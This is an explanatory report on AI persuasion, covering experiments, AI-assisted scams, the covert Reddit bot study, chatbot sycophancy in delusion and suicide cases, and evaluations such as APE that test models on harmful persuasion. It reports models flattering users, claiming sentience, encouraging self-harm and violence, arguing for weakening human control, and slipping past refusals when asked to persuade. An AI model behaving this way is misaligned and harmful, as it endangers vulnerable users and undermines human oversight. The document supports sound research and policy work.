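McVerry reports that Penn State researchers found people trust chattier chatbots more, and that they also tested whether giving people a way to check an answer makes them more sceptical. Their 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger could treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

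Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them had to press it, and the rest could choose to. A final group had no way to check. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and nearly half did so when it was optional.

People who choose to check an answer may already doubt it, so the optional button may look more effective than it is. The compulsory button is a better test because everyone has to press it, but McVerry does not give separate results for the two. The experiment also involved only one question, so it doesn't show whether people who had to press a button after every answer might soon stop reading what it showed.

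### Does an AI label help?

Labelling text as AI-written might put readers on their guard, which is one argument for requiring labels by law. The evidence that labels make text less persuasive is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labels did not reduce how persuasive messages were, and the AI label made no significant difference in Boissin and colleagues' experiment either.

By contrast, knowing that AI was involved made Ballot and colleagues' COVID-19 conversations and Niu and colleagues' fundraising letters less effective. The effect may depend on the subject, since a donor may want a sincere human appeal, while someone weighing evidence may not care who wrote it.

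An AI label also doesn't show whether the writer has an interest in misleading readers, which is what they most need to know. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment came closer to showing this. Even with those labels and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, the share choosing a sponsored book was only 5.7 percentage points lower, which could be due to chance. With samples of this size, the true reduction could be close to zero or as large as about 12 points. The comparison is also less certain because the researchers tested the labels a few weeks after the unlabelled version, on newly recruited people.

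Even with labels on the screen, the average detection score was only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have answered that the system was unbiased because it disclosed the sponsorship.

A warning about the persuader's motives can work better, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning of political bias did, but their warning also weakened the correction of a false belief. A label that makes people more sceptical of everything a model writes will protect them from its errors but also lead them to reject some of its good advice.

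### Are people really so gullible?

Several of these results suggest that people are not easily fooled. Quiz-takers rejected Claude's wrong answers more often than they accepted them, and they followed its advice nearly twice as often when the advice was right. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, deceptive explanations for false headlines were less convincing when their logic was faulty. In Akbulut and colleagues' health experiment, the model without manipulative instructions did no better than the information cards at changing people's minds.

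The best evidence is that people learned during the quiz. Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also compared how often quiz-takers followed Claude before and after they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one. The rate fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. With human persuaders, it hardly changed.

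This analysis was exploratory, and people who knew more may have been more likely both to catch the model and to ignore it later. But better-informed people did not ignore the human persuaders more, as they should have if knowledge explained the result. The quiz-takers seem to have judged the model by its record, although nobody had told them they were talking to a model.

They could do this because they knew some of the answers. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they are less likely to notice when it misleads them. Thinking carefully may not make up for this. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who scored well on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers were no better protected against deceptive feedback. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

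Perfect reasoning would not fully protect someone from a persuader who controls the information. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) draws on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how selective disclosure can steer a rational listener who knows the persuader's motives. Its experiments mostly tested models persuading other models, but an invented example shows how the theory applies to people.

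Suppose a dealer has 100 used cars, 30 good and 70 bad, and a customer will buy a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. With no information about individual cars, the customer buys nothing. The dealer then announces a test that all the good cars and 30 of the bad ones pass. Half of the 60 cars that pass are good, so the customer is willing to buy any of them. The dealer can sell 60 cars instead of the 30 that full disclosure would allow, without lying and without the customer making a mistake. A chatbot's users are in a weaker position than this customer because they don't know the rule that determines what it mentions.

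### Why it is hard to check claims during a conversation

The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds. Participants also had to read long messages and write replies in that time, and checking even one claim properly could take longer than the whole conversation.

Checking a few claims may also give false reassurance. If four in five claims are true, someone who checks three at random has about an even chance of finding no errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51) and may then trust the rest. Checking would not reveal paltering (misleading people with true statements), such as when a shopping chatbot praises a sponsored book accurately and gives a better one a single dull sentence.

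The experiments made checking harder than it is in ordinary life. Liu and colleagues barred quiz-takers from searching the web, Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books, and Akbulut and colleagues did not let people leave the browser window. Someone making a large purchase at home can think it over for a day, read reviews or ask a friend. The experiments therefore probably overstate how often a model would mislead a careful person about an important decision. They are a better guide to the many small choices that people don't think are worth checking.

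Researchers can miss mistakes too. Danry and colleagues illustrate their trivia questions with the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black, which they list as true. They label as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it after a crash, although flight recorders are orange.

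## What harm has persuasive AI done outside experiments?

Outside the laboratory, nobody randomly assigns people to a persuasive chatbot or a control group, so it is much harder to tell what effect a model's words had. Proving harm requires evidence that someone used AI, that it changed what a person believed or did, and that the change hurt someone. In most real cases, only the use of AI is well documented.

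| Type of case | Did someone use AI? | Did the AI persuade anyone? | Did harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance and investment scams | Yes, according to scam workers | Probably, but AI's share of the effect is unknown | Yes, victims lost billions of dollars, mostly in scams with no confirmed use of AI |
| Undisclosed comments on Reddit | Yes, the researchers admitted it | They reported that it did, but did not publish the results | Users were angry at the deception, but nobody measured further harm |
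| Covert influence operations | Yes, according to OpenAI | Not established | Not established |
| Delusions and self-harm | Yes, chat logs survive | Chatbots endorsed delusions, but their effect on belief is unproven | Yes, including deaths, but the cause is disputed |

### Romance scams and phishing

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends a stranger by text, builds trust over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of the Southeast Asian compounds where gangs run these scams. Most were low-level workers, and traffickers had forced many of them into the job. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% did the early work of finding victims and winning their trust.

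The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate messages, polish their wording and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Senior staff still took over to get the money, and forced labour was cheaper than paying for a model to hold the conversations.

These interviews are good evidence that scammers use AI, but they don't show how much more money AI brings in, because the gangs were already persuading victims without it. Translation lets a scammer approach people in another language, even if the translated message is no more persuasive than the original.

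The researchers ran a week-long trial with 22 volunteers to test whether a model could build trust on its own. The volunteers thought they were in a study of online friendship. Each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent that relied mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed an agenda based on real scams but kept the relationship platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

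The volunteers trusted the AI partner more, and 46% installed its app, compared with 18% for the human partner, a difference of about six people (ten versus four). The two partners also recommended different apps, and one may have been more appealing. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced criminals. Installing a free app during a university study is much less risky than sending a stranger one's savings. The trial shows that a model can pass as a friend for a week, but provides little evidence about how many people it could defraud.

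Phishing needs far less trust, since the victim only has to click a link in a deceptive email. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a trial with 101 people. Emails that AI produced without help got 54% of recipients to click, as did emails by human experts, while the control emails got 12%. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 25 people, and the true rate for the AI emails could be from about 35% to 73%. The trial therefore can't show that AI matches experts exactly, but both clearly beat the control emails. The main danger is that AI is far cheaper than experts for an attacker who wants to reach many people.

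### What official loss figures cover

The FBI's annual report on internet crime for 2025 was the first to count fraud involving AI separately. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints (about 2%) referred to AI. They accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses (about 4%).

The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that referred to AI and $21,000 across all complaints. This doesn't show that AI makes a scam twice as profitable, because investment scams tend to cause large losses and made up a larger share of the AI-linked total. They accounted for $632 million of the AI-linked losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is 71% of the AI-linked total, compared with 41% of losses across all complaints.

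The FBI said its AI figures could be too low. Victims often cannot tell whether a model wrote the messages they received. But a complaint that mentions AI may involve a cloned voice or faked video rather than persuasive text, and some victims may wrongly suspect AI. The $893 million is best read as the losses in cases where someone noticed or suspected AI, not as an estimate of the damage from AI persuasion.

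The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, also counts losses to scams. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that losses rose 27%, from $12.5 billion in 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025. Nearly half came from investment scams, where the average victim lost more than $10,000. The same person can report a loss to both the FTC and the FBI, so adding their totals would count some money twice. AI spread quickly in 2025, but other causes of fraud may have grown too, so the rise alone doesn't show how much AI contributed. The FBI's 2025 figures came out in April 2026, so annual totals for 2026 are unlikely before 2027.

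Fake charity appeals are harder to count. Charity fraud is not among the ten costliest types of crime that the FBI lists for 2025. If the bureau counts it as a separate type, reported losses were below $282 million, the figure for tenth-placed credit card and cheque fraud. Many victims probably never report it, because donors expect nothing back and may never find out that the charity was fake.

The list also doesn't show how many fake appeals used AI. The Save the Children experiment gives some reason for concern, because a fraudster could use Claude's approach to raise money for a charity that doesn't exist. However, the donors in that experiment risked only a small bonus.

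### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A team from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-generated comments there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, as Willison describes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The researchers read each comment to check for harmful content before posting it.

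The bots wrote more than a thousand comments. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, they posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Vice reported in *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit* that another bot scanned users' profiles for personal information that could help tailor the arguments.

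The researchers found the AI comments three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. The AI's success rate could still be low. If one human comment in 50 changed someone's mind, three to six AI comments in 50 would. The invented identities also make the cause unclear. A reader persuaded by someone claiming to be a trauma counsellor may be deferring to the counsellor's experience, and a human liar could exploit the same deference.

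The researchers eventually told the forum's moderators about the experiment, and the moderators informed the forum's 3.8 million members in April 2025. In their message to the moderators, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators disagreed, pointing out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the same forum without experimenting on people who had not consented.

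Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said it would make formal legal demands of the researchers, Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The university stood by its approval of the study but had given the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university also promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such studies. A university spokesperson said the researchers had decided not to publish their results, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

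People who came to the forum to argue with other people were indisputably deceived, since they revealed their views to a machine with a false life story. It is unknown whether anyone was worse off for having changed their mind. The best argument for running the experiment was that studying people who don't know they are taking part could have shown whether laboratory results hold in ordinary life. But without a published paper, other researchers cannot check the result, so the public learned little from an experiment that deceived the forum's members.

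### Covert influence operations

Governments and their contractors also pose as ordinary people to influence opinion. OpenAI regularly reports on accounts it has banned for this. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, covers several such operations and finds that they typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts.

One user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The model refused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which suggests much of the work was done outside ChatGPT.

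In June 2026 OpenAI described two more clusters of accounts, probably from China, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. According to its *June 2026 Threat Report*, the people running the accounts used invented personas, some posing as Chinese immigrants, to encourage an influencer who was criticising the United States. This tactic could help an operation with few followers, because the influencer already has an audience. The operators also used ChatGPT for routine work, including formatting data and writing code to automate logins.

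Two months later, in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, the company reported banning a cluster of Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute. The institute calls itself an expert community and says it is based in Israel.

OpenAI can see what these accounts asked for, so its reports are good evidence that people used AI, but weaker evidence of how it affected audiences. View counts show at most how many times a post appeared on a screen, not whether it changed anyone's mind, and some views may come from automated accounts.

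OpenAI also sees only operations that use its own products. A careful operator could run an open model on private computers, where no developer can monitor the requests. The operations developers catch may therefore be less skilled than those they miss, and a lack of proven influence so far doesn't show that all such operations fail.

### Delusions and self-harm

Scams and influence operations are run by people who have decided what their audience should believe, but the most serious alleged harms from chatbots often have no such person behind them. A user tells the chatbot, for example, that they have made a great discovery or are under surveillance, and the chatbot agrees and elaborates. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree with users sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot strengthens the user's existing belief without being told to, whereas the model in the debunking experiments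 was instructed to argue against what people believed.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who believed, or whose families believed, that their experience with a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers used another model to label the messages. Its labels matched the researchers' about as well as the researchers' labels matched each other's.

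More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in about a third of cases. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

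These percentages describe severe cases, not typical conversations. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study also had no comparison group.

Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot, and that one in 10,000 of them would develop a delusion this year even if chatbots did not exist. About 10,000 users would then become deluded, and many would probably discuss the delusion with the chatbot. Their logs could look much like those that Moore and colleagues collected. A sycophantic reply might still make such a delusion worse or delay treatment, but the logs alone cannot show how often that happens.

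Conversations tended to continue much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship, but this order of events doesn't establish the cause either. Affection from the chatbot may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply attached may both invite affection and talk for longer.

Moore and colleagues cite a separate review of psychiatrists' notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on people coming forward, but the notes record clinicians' judgements and don't test whether the chatbot caused harm. They also cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. Whether talking to a chatbot is harmful must therefore depend on the chatbot's design and the user's state.

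*DelusionEval* (2026) tested chatbots newer than the ones in those logs by giving them 677 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 users. Their replies still showed behaviours associated with delusional spirals. The test did not measure how such replies affect people.

### What the courts have decided about cause

According to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia alleged in 2024 that the companion app Character.AI had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead, which let her seek evidence from the company but did not decide whether the claims were true. The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a finding on whether the app caused his death.

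The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he started using it.

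Those facts would make causation harder to prove but would not rule it out. A bad reply may do the most harm to someone already at risk, and a chatbot that recommends a helpline many times can still write something dangerous in between. A court would have to decide what probably would have happened without the chatbot, which can't be read from a transcript.

Raine's case is now one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the recent suits, the father of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas without being asked. If that is true, the chatbot did more than agree with what the boy already thought. As of 1 December 2026, the cases had not yet resolved whether the law should treat ChatGPT as a product or a service.

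Eight American states also sued OpenAI in October. Their attorneys general allege that the company used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). If they prove this, the harm will look less like an accident. The company would have chosen a style of conversation that keeps people talking at the expense of their judgement, though nobody would have told the chatbot to promote a particular delusion.

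### Reach, repetition and trust

The experiments predict some of what happens in scams. They show that a model with a hidden goal can steer people's choices, usually without their noticing. Persuasion usually fades within months, but this does little to protect scam victims, because a scammer needs them to pay only once.

Persuasion can do serious harm even when its average effect is small. Suppose a scammer's messages reach a million people and one in 10,000 loses $10,000. The scammer would take $1 million from 100 victims. At that rate, the largest set of political experiments, with 76,977 participations, would have included only about eight such people, too few to change an average noticeably. Scammers also look for people who are lonely, wealthy and not very sceptical, and drop the rest early, while researchers average over everyone who takes part.

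The experiments are more likely to overstate the danger of influence operations, because people can scroll past a propaganda post. Even when Chen and colleagues offered payment, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the offer entered a conversation.

The effect of repeated persuasion is harder to judge. The hidden arguments in Velez and colleagues' study had little effect over eight weeks, but the subject rarely came up. People in Moore and colleagues' study averaged about 20,600 messages with their chatbots, often about what mattered most to them. A typical conversation in the contest between AI and human experts had six turns, or about 12 messages. Results from such short conversations cannot safely be extended to relationships with about 1,700 times as many messages.

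Trust also has time to grow in such a relationship. Participants in Gressel and colleagues' trial sent the AI partner 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive". The researchers told everyone the truth after a week. A scam victim gets no such explanation until the money is gone, and a deluded user may hear only agreement. Researchers cannot ethically let an experiment continue until it causes that kind of harm. They also screened volunteers for severe distress before this trial, so it could not show how a week with such a partner would affect the people most at risk.

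## Which safeguards and rules limit deceptive persuasion?

A developer can train its model to refuse to deceive people and can close the accounts of those who misuse it. Some developers also test new models for dangerous persuasive ability before release. Prosecutors and regulators can act once someone has done harm. Most of these safeguards depend on a company that controls the model and can see how people use it.

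### What developers tell their models

In the October version of its *Model Spec* (2025), a long document on how its models should behave, OpenAI commits to not allowing anyone to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine people's autonomy. An earlier version had a narrower rule against helping with targeted manipulation of political views. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists that rule among the "platform" rules, which rank above anything a business or user writes in a prompt.

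The narrower rule, which covers targeting, leaves people free to ask for an essay in favour of a smoking ban. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal details added only about 5% to the effect of a political conversation, so a rule about targeting does not address most of what makes a political chatbot persuasive. OpenAI addresses some of the rest by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, as it mentions in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google's policy for its generative AI products prohibits scams and impersonation meant to deceive.

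Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act, Claude should practically never deceive the people it talks to. Deception here includes creating false impressions with true statements, known as paltering, or with selective framing. Businesses that build on Claude may not use it to manipulate their own users.

However, the constitution applies its honesty rules only to sincere statements, so a persuasive essay a user requests does not count as a lie. This exception makes sense when the person who requests the argument also reads it. In the conspiracy experiments, one party wrote the instructions and another read the arguments, but Claude still argued for the theory 97% of the time.

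Written rules are weak evidence of how a model behaves. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average for following Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% for following OpenAI's. GPT-4.1 did worse on some key rules, including the one on political manipulation. In these comparisons, a model from the same company judged the answers and may have shared the judged model's blind spots. Both companies have since replaced these models.

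### The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE), which tests whether a model will try to talk people into harmful things. The evaluation targets a loophole in models' safeguards. Leading models refused practically every direct request for help with a crime, but many agreed to persuade someone else to commit it.

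In each test, the model being evaluated is told to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, whose belief in the statement starts at 20 or less out of 100, and replies over several turns. A third model reads the conversation and judges whether the latest message attempts to persuade.

The 600 statements fall into six groups of 100: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts, such as attacking strangers in the street.

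APE counts attempts to persuade, whether or not they succeed, because a message that fails with one reader may work on another. Counting attempts also lets researchers test topics that would be unethical to try on real people. Human annotators mostly agreed with the third model about what counted as an attempt.

In the August 2025 results, leading models tried to persuade the user of nearly every controversial or conspiratorial statement. Even the most cautious of them tried to do so for about a quarter of the plainly harmful statements. FAR.AI disclosed the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that newer versions of these companies' models made far fewer attempts.

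Kowal and colleagues published the next round in February 2026. The table shows the results for plainly harmful statements.

| Model | Share of plainly harmful statements it argued for |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Nearly 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | About 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near 0% |

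The reasoning setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. It made a large difference for Gemini 3 Pro and none for the GPT and Claude models, so more reasoning is not a dependable safeguard. The prompt mattered less. In the standard prompt, one sentence describes the task as a research study and another tells the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still argued for 75% of the harmful statements.

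The near-zero rates show that developers can train this behaviour almost entirely out of a capable model. Rates for Google's Gemini Pro models, however, rose and fell from one release to the next, with no overall trend towards refusal.

Safeguards against promoting conspiracy theories remained weak at all three companies. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for weakening human control, though earlier models had refused almost none. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues.

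A model with a low APE score may still comply with a harmful request if someone keeps trying. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests. If each attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The true chance is probably lower, because a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next.

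APE also explicitly instructs the model to persuade, so it cannot show how a model would respond to a vaguer instruction to increase sales or, as Kowal and colleagues acknowledge, whether it would manipulate someone on its own initiative. All three companies have since released newer models, so the table describes the situation in early 2026.

### Is persuasion a severe risk?

Large developers publish frameworks that describe which abilities they consider most dangerous, how they test for them, and what protections a model needs before release. OpenAI's first framework tracked four risks: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Its highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

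In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, the company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI handles persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning, and investigations into misuse, including covert influence operations.

Reasonable arguments support this decision. Most measured changes of opinion fade within months, and skilled people could deceive others long before language models existed. An influence operation also needs accounts and an audience. Testing the model's text cannot reveal whether an operation has them, but investigating real use might.

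In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even from its secondary list of risks for further research. He considered it one of the first framework's strengths that it had included persuasion. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a problem for society and regulators, or deal with it through its existing policies.

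The criteria do not clearly exclude persuasion, because randomised experiments measure it fairly well and a victim may never recover money sent to a scammer. Monitoring begins only after release, and OpenAI can monitor only its own services.

European rules have since brought the subject back into OpenAI's risk documents. Developers of general-purpose AI can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. The code lists harmful manipulation as a risk that developers of the most powerful models must assess. OpenAI endorsed the code, and in May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

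The new framework defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference and other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI sets three tiers of ability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI still bases its safety practice on the older framework, so it has not committed to withholding a model at any level of persuasive ability.

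OpenAI gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as an example of severe harm. Persuasion rarely causes that much harm in a single incident. Even combined, the AI-linked fraud losses that the FBI recorded for 2025 came to less than $1 billion.

### How Google tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. Under the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this would be likely to add severe, large-scale harm compared with a world without generative AI.

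If a model reaches that level, Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public. The company also recommends stronger protection against theft of the model, but not the strictest security, because it expects manipulation to cause harm relatively slowly and thinks society can build defences against it.

To find out how close a model is, Google DeepMind (2026) runs experiments with human participants, using the same design as Akbulut and colleagues' study. It measures efficacy (how much the model changes people's minds and choices) separately from propensity (how often it uses manipulative techniques). Separating the two makes sense because Akbulut and colleagues found that more frequent manipulation often did not make a model more persuasive.

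Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models but found no evidence that it was more effective at manipulation. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of changing a participant's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference was not statistically significant, but some of the error bars covered nearly the whole chart. The result offers little reassurance because a test that small could easily miss a real increase.

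Google has kept testing since. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes more than ten pages to harmful manipulation and includes testing by outsiders. Its tests of safeguards against misuse have headings for cyberattacks and for weapons but none for manipulation. xAI also assesses manipulation, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

Google's policy is easier to defend than OpenAI's. A company can test a model before release and still monitor it afterwards, and the test results give outsiders something to examine. But Google decides for itself whether a model has reached the critical level. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises this reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

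Google DeepMind may also consider whether competitors offer equally capable models with weaker protections, since its own release would then add less risk. That reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every company followed it, each could cite the others to justify its own release, and the least careful company would set the standard for all.

### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act applies whatever a developer has promised. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited some manipulative uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers companies that supply a system and organisations that use one. It applies only when all of these conditions hold:

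- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break the law without meaning to harm anyone, because the effect is enough. The word "purposefully" still leaves room for dispute, for example over whether the ban covers a chatbot that flatters a deluded user when nobody designed it to manipulate.

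The table applies the conditions to two hypothetical chatbots. One argues against conspiracy theories with accurate evidence. The other raises money for a real charity by promising that a sponsor will double each gift, although no sponsor exists.

| Condition | Debunking bot | Donation bot |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | No | Yes, the sponsor is invented |
| Impaired ability to decide | No, people get relevant facts | Yes, donors think their gift is worth twice as much |
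| A different decision | Possibly | Yes, for some donors |
| Significant harm | Unlikely | Depends on how much people give |

The debunking bot is lawful under Article 5. It would probably remain lawful even if it pretended to be a person, as Ballot and colleagues' chatbot did, because weakening belief in a false theory is unlikely to cause anyone significant harm.

The donation bot is a harder case. A pensioner who gives away €5,000 because of the false promise has a strong claim to have suffered significant harm, but someone who gives €5 does not. A regulator could argue that 100,000 such gifts harm the donors as a group, since the Act mentions groups and its preamble mentions harm that accumulates, though a court might not agree. The charity could still be liable under ordinary fraud law, which generally does not require each victim to lose a large sum.

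### The duty to disclose AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is already obvious. The Act sets 2 August 2026 as the start date for this rule. A fundraising chatbot that left European donors to guess whether they were talking to an AI, as participants in the Save the Children experiment had to, would break the rule even if everything it wrote was true.

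The duty covers direct interaction, so it does not apply to every AI-written appeal. A separate rule covers AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A charity could therefore have a model draft its letters, then check them itself and mail them without a label.

Evidence is mixed on whether labeling AI protects people from persuasion. A better reason to require labels is that people have a right to know what they are talking to, whether or not the label makes them harder to persuade.

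### American law on bots and fundraising

In the United States, general laws against fraud provide much of the protection against deceptive persuasion. The federal wire fraud statute makes it a crime to get someone's money by lying to them online, whether a person or a model composes the lie. State attorneys general can also sue over deceptive charity appeals. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed such a case against fundraisers accused of misleading donors about where their money would go. The invented sponsor would be a problem under these laws even if every gift were small.

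Rules about disclosing bots are narrower. A 2018 California law prohibits people from hiding that an account is a bot in order to deceive someone into a purchase or influence their vote. The law appears not to cover undisclosed bots that ask for charitable donations, because a donation is neither a purchase nor a vote. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure that a companion chatbot is AI when a reasonable person might think it was human.

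A state that wanted to extend disclosure rules to fundraising would have to consider constitutional free speech protections. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule requiring professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past gifts had reached the charities. But the court indicated that a state could require them to disclose that they were professionals. A duty to disclose that the fundraiser is an AI looks more like the rule the court was willing to accept.

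### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot monitor conversations or close accounts. Users can also train the model to stop refusing requests. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one by choosing the best of its draft replies.

Many open models need no such work. In a five-week student project, Mutalib Begmuratov ran part of APE on four of them, using 100 statements that promoted conspiracy theories, and the models argued for the theories in 85% to 100% of cases. In a preliminary test, Begmuratov also found that a newer version of the Chinese model DeepSeek was much more likely to comply with harmful requests than its predecessor. Small models that refused harmful requests in major languages did so less reliably in Uzbek, so tests in English can overstate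 how well a model's safeguards work in other languages.

The law still applies to someone who uses an open model to deceive people, but investigators have to find that person without the developer's records. Banks, phone companies and social networks may have a better chance of noticing the scam, because a scammer needs to reach victims and collect their money.

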